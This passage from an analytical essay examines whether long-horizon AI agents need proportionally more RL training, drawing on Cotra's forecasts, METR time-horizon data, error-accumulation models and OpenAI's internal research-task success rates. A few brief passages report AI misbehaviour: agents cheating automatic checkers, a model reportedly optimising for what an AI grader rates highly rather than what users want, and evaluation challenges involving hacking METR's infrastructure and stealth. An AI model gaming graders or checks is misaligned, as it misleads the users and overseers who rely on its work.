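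Some of the people Cotra consulted in 2020 expected this kind of training, as did readers who discussed her draft soon after its release. Those readers concluded that the average horizon could stay short even if the model also practised tasks lasting days. Developers did train models this way, at least up to 2025.

But averaging makes H less useful to a forecaster. An AI that can work as a personal assistant should be harder to build than one that can summarise an article, and H was the main input in Cotra's model that could represent this difference. If developers build both by pretraining on the same text, their average horizons are almost the same. The average also shows that developers used little training compute on long episodes, but not how the models learned so much from them.

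### Starting from a model that sometimes succeeds

If every attempt at a task fails, RL has nothing to strengthen. A network with random parameters would produce random tokens and practically never solve anything. Pretraining removes much of this problem, because a pretrained model can already solve some problems some of the time. Epoch AI describes an OpenAI chart of its reasoning models' scores on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. An early version of o1, with about a ten-thousandth as much RL as o3, scored around 25%. A model that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts at a problem has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts.

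Developers can raise the initial success rate further by first training the model to imitate good solutions. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini, then gave it only 90 steps of RL. Each step used 64 problems with eight attempts at each, for a total of 46,080 attempts, compared with the trillion data points in the illustration. Nvidia similarly trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. RL took little compute for these models partly because other companies' models had already found the solutions. A company with the best model has no stronger model to imitate, so Epoch AI doubts that these examples reveal much about what OpenAI spent.

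A better pretrained model also seems to need less RL. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters and a much larger one that uses 17 billion at a time. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of the field, the larger model matched and then passed the smaller one's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute. The two models differed in more than size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, but it suggests that developers can replace some RL training with a better pretrained model.

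The same reasoning may extend to longer tasks. On the curve fitted to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5, the model would complete about 22% of tasks that take people 40 hours, though its 50% horizon was about five hours. If it had a 22% chance on every such task, eight attempts would include at least one success 86% of the time, which is often enough for RL to work. Training on those successes could then make the model good enough to succeed occasionally at still longer tasks. But 22% is an average over tasks of different difficulty, and METR found that GPT-5 always failed at some tasks and always succeeded at others of similar length. Tasks the model always fails would give RL no successes to train on, so this kind of progress would be uneven.

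### Many attempts at the same problem

A single success may mean only that the problem was easy. Group-relative methods correct for this by comparing several attempts at the same problem. In the version that Khatri and colleagues started from, the model makes 16 attempts, and the training procedure calculates an advantage for each attempt i from its reward r_i:

advantage_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

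Suppose four of the 16 attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If 12 succeed instead, each success gets only 0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. A success on a hard problem therefore changes the model more than a success on an easy one.

Subtracting the average can remove a lot of noise. If half the problems have a 90% success rate and half have a 10% success rate, the variance of the reward is 0.25 across all the problems but only 0.09 among attempts at any one problem. Nearly two-thirds of the variance comes from which problem the model got, and comparing attempts at the same problem removes it. Older RL methods often train a second network to predict how well the model should do. Group-relative methods use the results of the other attempts instead. Dividing by the standard deviation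 seems to matter less. Khatri and colleagues got similar results whether they divided by the standard deviation of the group, divided by that of the whole batch, or didn't divide at all.

The method works best with rewards that a program can check automatically, such as whether a maths answer is correct or code passes its tests. Human raters may disagree about the same answer, and a network trained to imitate them makes mistakes of its own. An automatic checker gives identical answers the same reward and can do so millions of times at little cost, although agents can still cheat it.

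Neither automatic checks nor groups of attempts show which action in a long episode determined whether it succeeded. Using a group also multiplies the work, since 16 attempts at a 12-hour task add up to 192 hours.

Khatri and colleagues provide some evidence on how much longer episodes cost in practice. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train the smaller model on maths problems, and found that the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

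R_C − R_0 = (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R_0 is the pass rate before the RL that the curve covers, R_C is the pass rate after C units of compute, and A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute that gives half the total gain, and a larger B makes the curve steeper. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half.

According to the survey's summary of this work, letting the model write longer answers raised the best performance it could reach but made learning less efficient at first. The theory of credit assignment predicts roughly this, although the slowdown was small enough that the longer answers were eventually worth it. The answers were at most about 32,000 tokens long, and the model wrote each one without interacting with anything. An agent that works for days and has to wait for tools could learn much less efficiently.

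Ordinary engineering also mattered a great deal. Khatri and colleagues' software computed token probabilities slightly differently when the model was writing answers than when it was learning from them. Correcting this with more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Cotra's formula has no separate term for this kind of correction, which improved learning at the same episode length, so she would have counted it as general algorithmic progress.

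### How short skills add up to long tasks

If a task requires every step to go right and the model makes a mistake on 1% of steps, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. With mistakes on 0.1% of steps, it has an even chance of completing 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula for the number of steps a model can complete with probability s, if it gets each step right with probability p:

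H_s = ln(s) / ln(p)

When the per-step success rate p is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can do. To double its horizon four times, a model that starts at 99% has to improve to 99.5%, then 99.75%, then about 99.88% and finally about 99.94%. On a test of single steps, progress would seem to have almost stopped. Steady training on short problems could therefore produce exponential growth in METR's time horizons without much practice at long tasks.

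Sinha and colleagues tested whether real models behave this way. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The model had all the knowledge and instructions it needed, so it could fail only by making a mistake in execution.

Most of the models got the first step right almost every time, but they failed much sooner than a constant error rate would predict. Qwen3-32B, the best model in one of the experiments, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns, while a model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to fall that low. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen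 proportion of mistakes. The more mistakes they included, the lower the accuracy on the hundredth turn, even for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning". It seems to happen because models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, and a history full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely.

Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may have trained the models to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Alternatively, earlier answers may have influenced these models less because the software removes the reasoning from previous turns. Removing the earlier history also helped models that did not reason, which supports the second explanation but does not rule out the first.

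The researchers also measured how many steps a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Assuming a constant error rate, one can convert each result into the chance of a mistake on one step.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied mistakes per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

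All four models get more than 99.8% of steps right, so they would score almost the same on a short test, but GPT-5 can do 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-V3 could do at most six steps when it had to answer immediately, while DeepSeek-R1, made from the same base model using RL on reasoning problems, could do more than 100. Part of this difference is because R1 could write out its working, which also helps models without RL. Neither model needed training on adding up hundreds of words.

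Adding numbers is a favourable case for this kind of transfer because step 2,000 requires the same skill as step 2, which is not true of most real projects. But in a real project, a programmer can notice a mistake and fix it, whereas the running total stays wrong after one mistake. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were much more likely to adapt after a mistake than an early version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat what had not worked. An agent that recovers from half its mistakes can get about twice as far into a task as one that recovers from none, even if both make mistakes equally often.

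### Whether agents have a half-life

Ord proposed a version of the same idea that applies directly to METR's tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that an agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute the task would take a person. If its 50% horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If an agent fails at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task squares its chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work then has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which answers Ord's question of why an agent that can do one day's work can't simply do it twice. One would expect a constant failure rate if long tasks consisted of many short ones, each of which could ruin the whole, and if agents rarely recovered from failures.

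Ord's model predicts that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, this gives 19 minutes, close to METR's 15. For Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, it gives 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27. The Opus 4.5 figure is noisy, but 80% horizons are shorter than predicted across models. Kwa and colleagues found them to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while Ord's model predicts about three times.

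Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second parameter, k, to the curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale. If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is less than 1, the longer an agent has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton's estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI models and were about 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 would be 44 minutes, closer to 27 than the half-life model's figure but still too long. A horizon of 27 minutes would require a k of about 0.48. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower k than earlier models and was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate was about the same.

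The curve may also fall slowly because some tasks are harder for an agent than others. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and the rest are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The table compares the average success rate with what a single half-life would predict from the result at one hour.

| Task length | Average of hard and easy tasks | Single half-life |
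|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 73% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 58% | 53% |
| 4 hours | 45% | 28% |
| 8 hours | 36% | 8% |
| 16 hours | 25% | 0.6% |

At 16 hours, nearly all of the agent's successes are on easy tasks, which makes the average fall more slowly even though the agent does not get more reliable as it works.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's usual curves cannot distinguish this from a failure rate that really falls within each task. Repeated runs can help distinguish the two. If a task has a constant failure rate, two independent runs of it are as likely to both succeed as one run of a similar task twice as long. In the example, two one-hour runs both succeed 58% of the time, the same as a single two-hour run. If both shorter runs succeed more often than the longer run, the failure rate is probably rising within tasks. If they both succeed less often, it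 is probably falling.

When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling failure rate. The five models with the longest horizons in METR's original data showed signs of a rising one. The newer TH1.1 data gave a weaker result, which disappeared for the leading models when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The test also assumes that runs are independent and that longer tasks are not systematically harder per minute. If they are, the failure rate could appear to rise even if agents do not deteriorate as they work. Zhao suggests settling this by testing agents on the same task cut off at several lengths.

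How much a model can gain from short practice depends on why agents fail at long tasks. If they fail because mistakes build up, making fewer mistakes on short steps should lengthen their horizons quickly. But if long tasks are harder per minute because they require something that short ones do not, better reliability on short steps will eventually stop helping, and developers will have to pay for more practice on long tasks.

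### What developers have spent on RL

Few companies disclose how much RL they do, and the published figures cover different things.

| Model | RL compute | Relative to pretraining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Under 10^20 FLOP | Under 0.01% | Epoch AI |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | About 10^23 FLOP | Under 1% | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 GPU-hours | 3.75% | Khatri and colleagues |
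| DeepSeek-R1 | About 6 × 10^23 FLOP | About 20% | Epoch AI |
| o3 | Ten times as much as o1 | Not published | Epoch AI, from OpenAI's chart |
| Grok 4 | Not published | About 100% | Ord's reading of xAI's chart |

The two DeepSeek rows differ by a factor of five. The models were trained differently: R1-Zero is an experimental version that DeepSeek trained by RL without first showing it examples. But R1's higher figure may also be too high, because it is an outside estimate based on two trillion generated tokens, while R1-Zero's comes from reported GPU-hours. Either way, R1 roughly matched o1 with much less RL than pretraining.

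By 2026 some developers were apparently using a far larger share of training compute for RL. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by a marketing agency, reports that the software company Cursor used more compute for RL on its coding model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the underlying model.

These figures leave out failed runs and experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of research and development compute at all three companies it examined. RL may need more experimentation than pretraining, since developers must find out which problems and rewards work. The total compute needed to teach a model to do long tasks could therefore be several times that of the final run. Cotra's formula covers only the final run, so the narrower figures are the right ones for comparing her forecast with the models.

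Data on the length of RL episodes are even scarcer. Khatri and colleagues limited most episodes to about 16,000 tokens, including the problem, and in some experiments doubled the limit to about 32,000, or about three hours at three tokens per subjective second. Zhang's 2026 survey puts agents' episodes at 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, or nine to 46 subjective hours, but the companies with the best agents have not said how much of their training uses episodes that long. By this measure, models have had some practice in Cotra's medium range, which starts at 17 minutes, but vastly fewer such episodes than the trillion her formula would require.

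Episodes also tend to get longer during training, as the model learns to use more reasoning. In DeepSeek's paper, R1-Zero's answers lengthened from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps of RL, though nobody had set out to lengthen them. Each attempt therefore uses little compute while the model is still learning to succeed at all, and more later, which gives developers some of the benefits of a curriculum. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps.

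### Growth from a low base

The compute needed for long episodes may have been easy to overlook because developers did so little RL at first. If RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute, the first tenfold increase hardly changes total training compute, but each later one adds much more.

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
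| 10% | 1.1 | 9% |
| 100% | 2 | 82% |
| 1,000% | 11 | 450% |

Ord's essay *How well does RL scale* argues that the gains of 2024 and 2025 were unusually cheap because RL compute started from such a low base. He estimates that developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold by October 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would make the total cost roughly a million times as large, which is impossible for the foreseeable future. Ord expected that RL compute could grow perhaps another tenfold beyond GPT-5 before further growth became expensive. Epoch AI had made a similar argument earlier in 2025, noting that OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 with ten times as much RL. At that pace, RL would catch up with the largest training budgets within about a year and could then grow only as fast as those budgets, about fourfold a year.

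On this account, short tasks and pretraining did not permanently remove the cost of long-horizon training. For a couple of years, developers could cover it with a small part of their budgets, but further growth in time horizons should become slower or much more expensive. *METR Time Horizons*, the post that estimated growth at tenfold a year, therefore predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once RL used a sizable share of compute.

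But the link between RL spending and time horizons was already weaker than this argument implies. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes an earlier expectation that much larger RL runs might produce 8-hour horizons by the middle of that year, which did not happen. METR's doubling time fell from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025, a noticeable improvement but small for such large increases in RL. If scaling up RL tenfold every few months sped up progress only this much, ending those increases might not slow it much.

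Redwood Research expected doubling times of about 170 days over the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's 3 hours 34 minutes in August 2025, that pace would have produced a horizon of about 18 hours 13 months later, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The second-hand report that Astra can do about a working week of work suggests a horizon roughly twice as long. METR's November 2026 estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time would give about 43 hours over the same period. So horizons grew faster than Redwood Research expected, and the predicted slowdown had not appeared in METR's overall trend by late 2026. However, a single growth rate fitted to several years of models could hide a slowdown in the last few months, and the post's prediction also covered 2027.

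Horizons at 80% reliability briefly seemed to support the low-base argument. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* commented that they had risen quickly up to o3 and then apparently returned to a slower trend, as one would expect if the easy gains from RL were running out. Opus 4.6 was still close to that slower trend despite its 12-hour horizon at 50%. Claude Mythos Preview then reached about four hours at 80%, according to Naam's reading of METR's chart, nearly nine times the 27 minutes METR had measured for Opus 4.5 on its older tasks. The change of tasks makes the exact ratio unreliable, but growth seems to have continued.

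Growth may have continued partly because total budgets kept rising. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and expected OpenAI and Anthropic to keep expanding faster than the world total in 2026. Methods may also have become more efficient. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI argues that developers have probably learned to get much more out of each unit of RL compute since o1 and o3. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* describes an earlier gain of this kind, attributing o1's advance over GPT-4o to a better algorithm, without a large increase in training compute.

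If developers kept horizons growing in 2026 mainly by spending many times more on RL, then longer tasks do require much more training, as Cotra's multiplier predicts, but the increase came later than her formula implied because models had already learned so much in pretraining. If developers relied mainly on better methods and better pretrained models, the multiplier may stay small even for tasks that take weeks. Published figures don't show which mattered more, because the companies that trained the models with the longest horizons have not disclosed their RL budgets.

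## Where slow or unclear feedback still limits agents

Most of the long tasks that agents have learned to do come with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. A weaker form of Cotra's assumption could therefore still be true. Agents may improve more slowly when feedback comes late or is too vague for a program to score, even if length alone doesn't add much to the training a task needs. A team that chooses a research direction may wait a year to find out whether it chose well. Someone grading a philosophical argument can finish in minutes, but has no answer key to check the grade against.

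Feedback can also help both during training, by determining which behaviour is strengthened, and while the finished agent works, by showing it what to fix. Cotra's effective horizon concerns only feedback during training, but much of the evidence about recent agents mixes the two.

### Tasks that an agent can check for itself

The longest tasks agents can do are software projects with reliable tests that are easy to run. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, as of March 2026, the 50% time horizon on such software engineering (SWE) projects was about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, if the projects required few new ideas. Redwood had expected a factor of about four, and now considers even a factor well over 100 plausible. Twenty times the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is 240 hours, or six working weeks. Redwood's range was one month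 to several years, assuming the agent could spend about as much as it would cost to have people do the work.

These figures are judgements based on a few demonstrations, not measurements on a suite of timed tasks. In two demonstrations, agents worked on software that would take people 3 to 30 years to write. With an hour or two of written guidance at the start and occasional reminders to keep going, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The code was low quality, and one program still had bugs and missing features. METR has more systematic evidence from MirrorCode, a benchmark it built with Epoch AI, in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report*, agents could complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks.

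Agents can do so much of this work because they can write tests, run them, fix whatever fails, and repeat. If an agent makes a mistake on 5% of steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins the project, it has an even chance of getting through about 14 steps without tests. If tests catch 95% of its mistakes and it always fixes those, only 0.25% of steps leave an uncorrected mistake. It then has an even chance of getting through about 277 steps, which is also an increase by a factor of about 20, even though it makes mistakes just as often.

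This explanation depends on feedback during the work, not during training. METR's tasks have automatic scoring too, so developers can train on similar ones, but the agent often can't see how it will be scored. Redwood Research distinguishes tasks that the agent can check itself, tasks that only developers can easily check, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. It thinks performance drops most when the agent can't check its own work, and that the further drop is much smaller when developers can't easily check it either. If so, slow feedback in training is a smaller obstacle than agents' success at programming might suggest.

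However, the two kinds of feedback are hard to separate because tasks that an agent can easily check are also the easiest to train on. Redwood also attributes part of the gap to the tasks left unsolved in METR's suite, many of which are not typical software projects.

### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November 2026 update included some tasks without a clear answer. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the update's title, Kinniment and colleagues say that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

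Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article on the evaluation-design task, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. METR itself rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's rating is the better guide because its researchers did the scoring. Both accounts could be accurate if the bar is a minimum standard of competence, because a design can meet that standard without being worth building.

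The rating improved within a year, so agents are making progress on tasks of this kind. But we can't tell whether they are improving more slowly than at programming, because nobody knows how far apart METR's categories are. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A program can score thousands of attempts at a coding task, while a researcher has to read and assess each proposed evaluation, so results on judgment tasks will probably be fewer and coarser.

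The two tasks lack different kinds of feedback. Finding out whether an evaluation is any good takes time, because someone has to build it and run models on it. With philosophical arguments, waiting does not help, because even experts may go on disagreeing. Models have presumably been trained on a great deal of philosophy, but little of it comes with a reliable grade. The weaker form of the assumption would predict poor results on both tasks.

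Slow or unclear feedback explains some weaknesses in judgment less well. METR's June 2026 report drew on eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. Agents did significantly worse when they needed strategic judgment, stealth or a good model of an adversary. An intruder may find out within seconds that someone has noticed the intrusion, but even such quick and clear feedback comes too late to undo the mistake.

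### OpenAI's own research tasks

Companies can also look at how agents do on the work that employees give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates that the company's agents, working on their own, succeeded on 23% of tasks requiring two to four hours of human work in March and 46% in October. On tasks requiring four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

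The rates differ greatly by kind of work. OpenAI gives figures for monitoring training runs, launching them, and writing the inference and serving code that runs finished models for users. A Russian-language account, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds two more.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
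| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates from August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

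Agents did well at communication, although it is hard to write a program that judges whether a message to colleagues is good. They did worst at inference code, which can be run and timed. One would expect a different order if agents mainly needed quick, automatic checks. Building training environments fits that expectation better, because a flawed environment can look fine until a model has trained in it. Redwood Research also considers such environments fairly hard to verify.

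The comparison is rough because the tasks probably differ in length. Watching a training run may be a short job, while changing the code that serves a model to millions of users may take days. The standard of success may also differ, since a vague answer to a technical question can count as a success if nobody objects, but code that crashes can't. The rates therefore show that the kind of work matters a great deal, but not that feedback is the reason.

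OpenAI warned that some of the improvement since March may also come from changes in which tasks researchers give the agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). At the success rates in the table, if half the tasks were monitoring and half were inference code, the overall success rate would be 52%. If researchers then moved to 70% monitoring, it would rise to 63% even though the agents had not improved.

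The change could equally go the other way. Between May and October, the time agents worked for each researcher rose elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day. Researchers who come to trust agents may give them harder problems, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the agents' improvement. Without a fixed set of tasks, nobody can tell which effect was larger.

### How far company work falls short of the benchmark

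The writer Ramez Naam argues from these data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He estimates that agents have an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes on OpenAI's internal tasks and about nine minutes on Google's. He estimates that the benchmark horizons of comparable models would be about nine hours, or 33 times OpenAI's figure, and about six hours, or 41 times Google's. Google DeepMind published a chart similar to OpenAI's when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but it covers only one period and so shows no trend.

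Those benchmark horizons are extrapolations. The latest 80% horizon measured by METR in Naam's comparison is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. For newer models, he estimates the horizon using a rule of thumb that it doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability. If the companies' figures were compared with the four-hour measurement instead, the gaps would be 15 and 27 times. The extrapolation roughly doubles the gap at OpenAI and adds less at Google, but both gaps remain large without it.

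METR's times come mostly from people who are new to the task, while the companies estimate how long their own work would take. If the companies' researchers were ten times faster than METR's testers, the highest estimate Naam mentions, the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps would shrink to about threefold and fourfold. If they were three times faster, the gaps would still be about 11-fold and 14-fold. The difference in whose time is measured could explain most of the gap, but only at the top of the estimated range.

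Redwood Research had estimated in March that horizons on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Naam's figures suggest this was too optimistic, unless Redwood needed a smaller correction for expertise.

**The 80% level.** OpenAI's two success rates make it possible to see how much the choice of threshold matters. Suppose that each rate applies to a task in the geometric middle of its range, 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. Drawing METR's type of curve through the two points for each month gives these horizons:

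| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1 h 34 min | 5 h 39 min | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The 80% horizons are very uncertain because they are far shorter than the shortest tasks used to draw the curves. The October figure matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, since he got his figure by adjusting upwards a lower one that OpenAI had reported. But the pattern agrees with his observation that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. Agents improved a lot on tasks they usually failed and much less on tasks they usually completed.

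At 50%, the rate of progress is closer to the benchmark's. The doubling time is five months, somewhat longer than METR's 3.6 months. The best horizon on METR's suite was about 12 hours in early 2026, 14 times the March figure in the table. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a working week is 18 times the October figure. The gap is large at both dates but grew only a little, while Naam finds a rapidly growing gap at 80%.

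Horizons at high success thresholds are also sensitive to flawed tasks. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of three hours and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes on tasks that can be completed. If one task in ten is impossible because the instructions are wrong or a tool is broken, its measured 50% horizon falls to about 2 hours 12 minutes and its 80% horizon to ten minutes. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for such problems and says the uncertainty in the adjustment does not change his overall conclusions much.

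The exact number of minutes means little. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that difficulty for AI hardly changes across METR tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. If the same is true of company tasks, a small change in an agent's success rate could move its 80% horizon from a few minutes to half an hour, and the gap between nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI may not reflect a real difference between their agents.

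An 80% horizon is still worth knowing, because many people want to hand over work without redoing it. A researcher with good tests can use an agent that fails half the time, since failed attempts are easy to spot and discard. Without good tests, a wrong result may go into the next experiment. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Slow or unclear feedback can therefore limit how useful an agent is even if it doesn't affect how often the agent succeeds.

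### Context, tools, ideas and training tasks

Company work differs from METR's tasks both in its feedback and in how much unstated context it requires. An employee may know that a colleague is about to replace part of the system, or what a manager means by a vaguely worded request. An agent that lacks this information can do careful work on the wrong problem. The newsletter Understanding AI describes METR's tasks as well-defined, self-contained and easily verified, so they avoid most of this problem. METR acknowledges, in a passage quoted by Witkin, that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgments. Tasks with fast feedback therefore also tend to have little missing context, and a low success rate on company tasks could come from slow or unclear feedback or from missing context.

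Missing context and awkward tools probably explain some of OpenAI's lowest success rates better than slow feedback does. An agent can quickly tell whether a training run has started, yet agents succeeded at launching runs only 35% of the time. Slow feedback may matter more for inference code, which an agent can test on a small scale with little compute, but testing it on a full-sized system may take much more. OpenAI could separate these explanations by giving agents the relevant documents and conversations for some tasks and not for others, then scoring both groups the same way. If success rose sharply with the added information, missing context would be the main obstacle.

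Even when feedback is fast, a shortage of ideas can hold agents back. METR tested this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, so a competitor can find out within minutes whether a change helps. METR started six models from a highly optimised record and gave each run a budget of up to $10,000, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive*. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress.

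METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, mostly on ideas that fail. At that price, $10,000 of human work would buy about 4%, well above what either model achieved. The estimate is very uncertain because METR based it on interviews with two contributors and a model's guesses about past work. Still, the result shows that a quick, objective score was not enough for these agents to match people. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could go into the project, but that many were not very original. Redwood Research saw something similar when its agents tried to improve an already well-optimised part of AI development. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress.

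OpenAI researchers also credit people with most of the important ideas. According to Infobae, pretraining researchers said that people came up with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers are describing their own work and may overstate people's role, but their accounts suggest that the gap between agents and people in coming up with ideas is narrowing too.

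A shortage of training tasks is the hardest explanation to separate from slow feedback, because slow feedback helps cause the shortage. Developers can turn existing programs and their tests into thousands of coding problems. But to make one problem about choosing a research project, someone may have to carry out the project to learn whether it was a good choice. Redwood thinks good judgment currently comes mostly from pretraining or from RL in the same field, and carries over poorly between fields. It estimates that pretraining progress is two to three times slower than overall AI progress, which would explain why judgment lags in fields where developers have few tasks to train on.

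Cotra's formula counts the computation a model uses while it gathers experience, but not the time and other resources its experiments require. A six-month experiment takes six months however fast the model thinks, and may use far more compute than the model itself. Redwood doubts that developers can generally let agents use as many resources in RL as they would in real work. But it suggests that skill in using expensive resources might carry over from smaller experiments, in which case developers would need few full-sized ones.

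Developers can also avoid waiting for results by having another AI model grade the work, but the agent may then learn to produce whatever the grader rates highly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what its user wanted. Mowshowitz thinks the model is very good at producing work an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is an impression from early use, not a controlled test, and it can't establish how OpenAI trained the model. If he is right about the cause, OpenAI made feedback faster but less accurate, as Cotra warned could happen with proxy rewards.

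## What happened to the forecasts that used horizon length

In 2022, three years before METR published its first task time horizons, Cotra gave up part of her argument for long training horizons. She moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030. Forecasters later used METR's measurements to estimate when horizons would be long enough for AI to take over software engineering. Both kinds of forecast have underestimated progress at least once.

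### Cotra's 2022 revision

In 2020 Cotra pictured a transformative model as one that could do almost anything a remote worker can do, especially in scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, because AI progress would then speed up many times over and the other abilities would soon follow.

This lower bar also weakened her main argument for long horizons, which was that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. She now thought the first transformative models might not need that ability, since machine-learning work produces a lot of code for a model to imitate and many of its steps give quick feedback. She gave more weight to short horizons, including the possibility that training would take about as much compute as scaling a language model up to roughly the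 size of the brain. That would mean a horizon of about one subjective second, compared with 32 seconds at the middle of her original short range.

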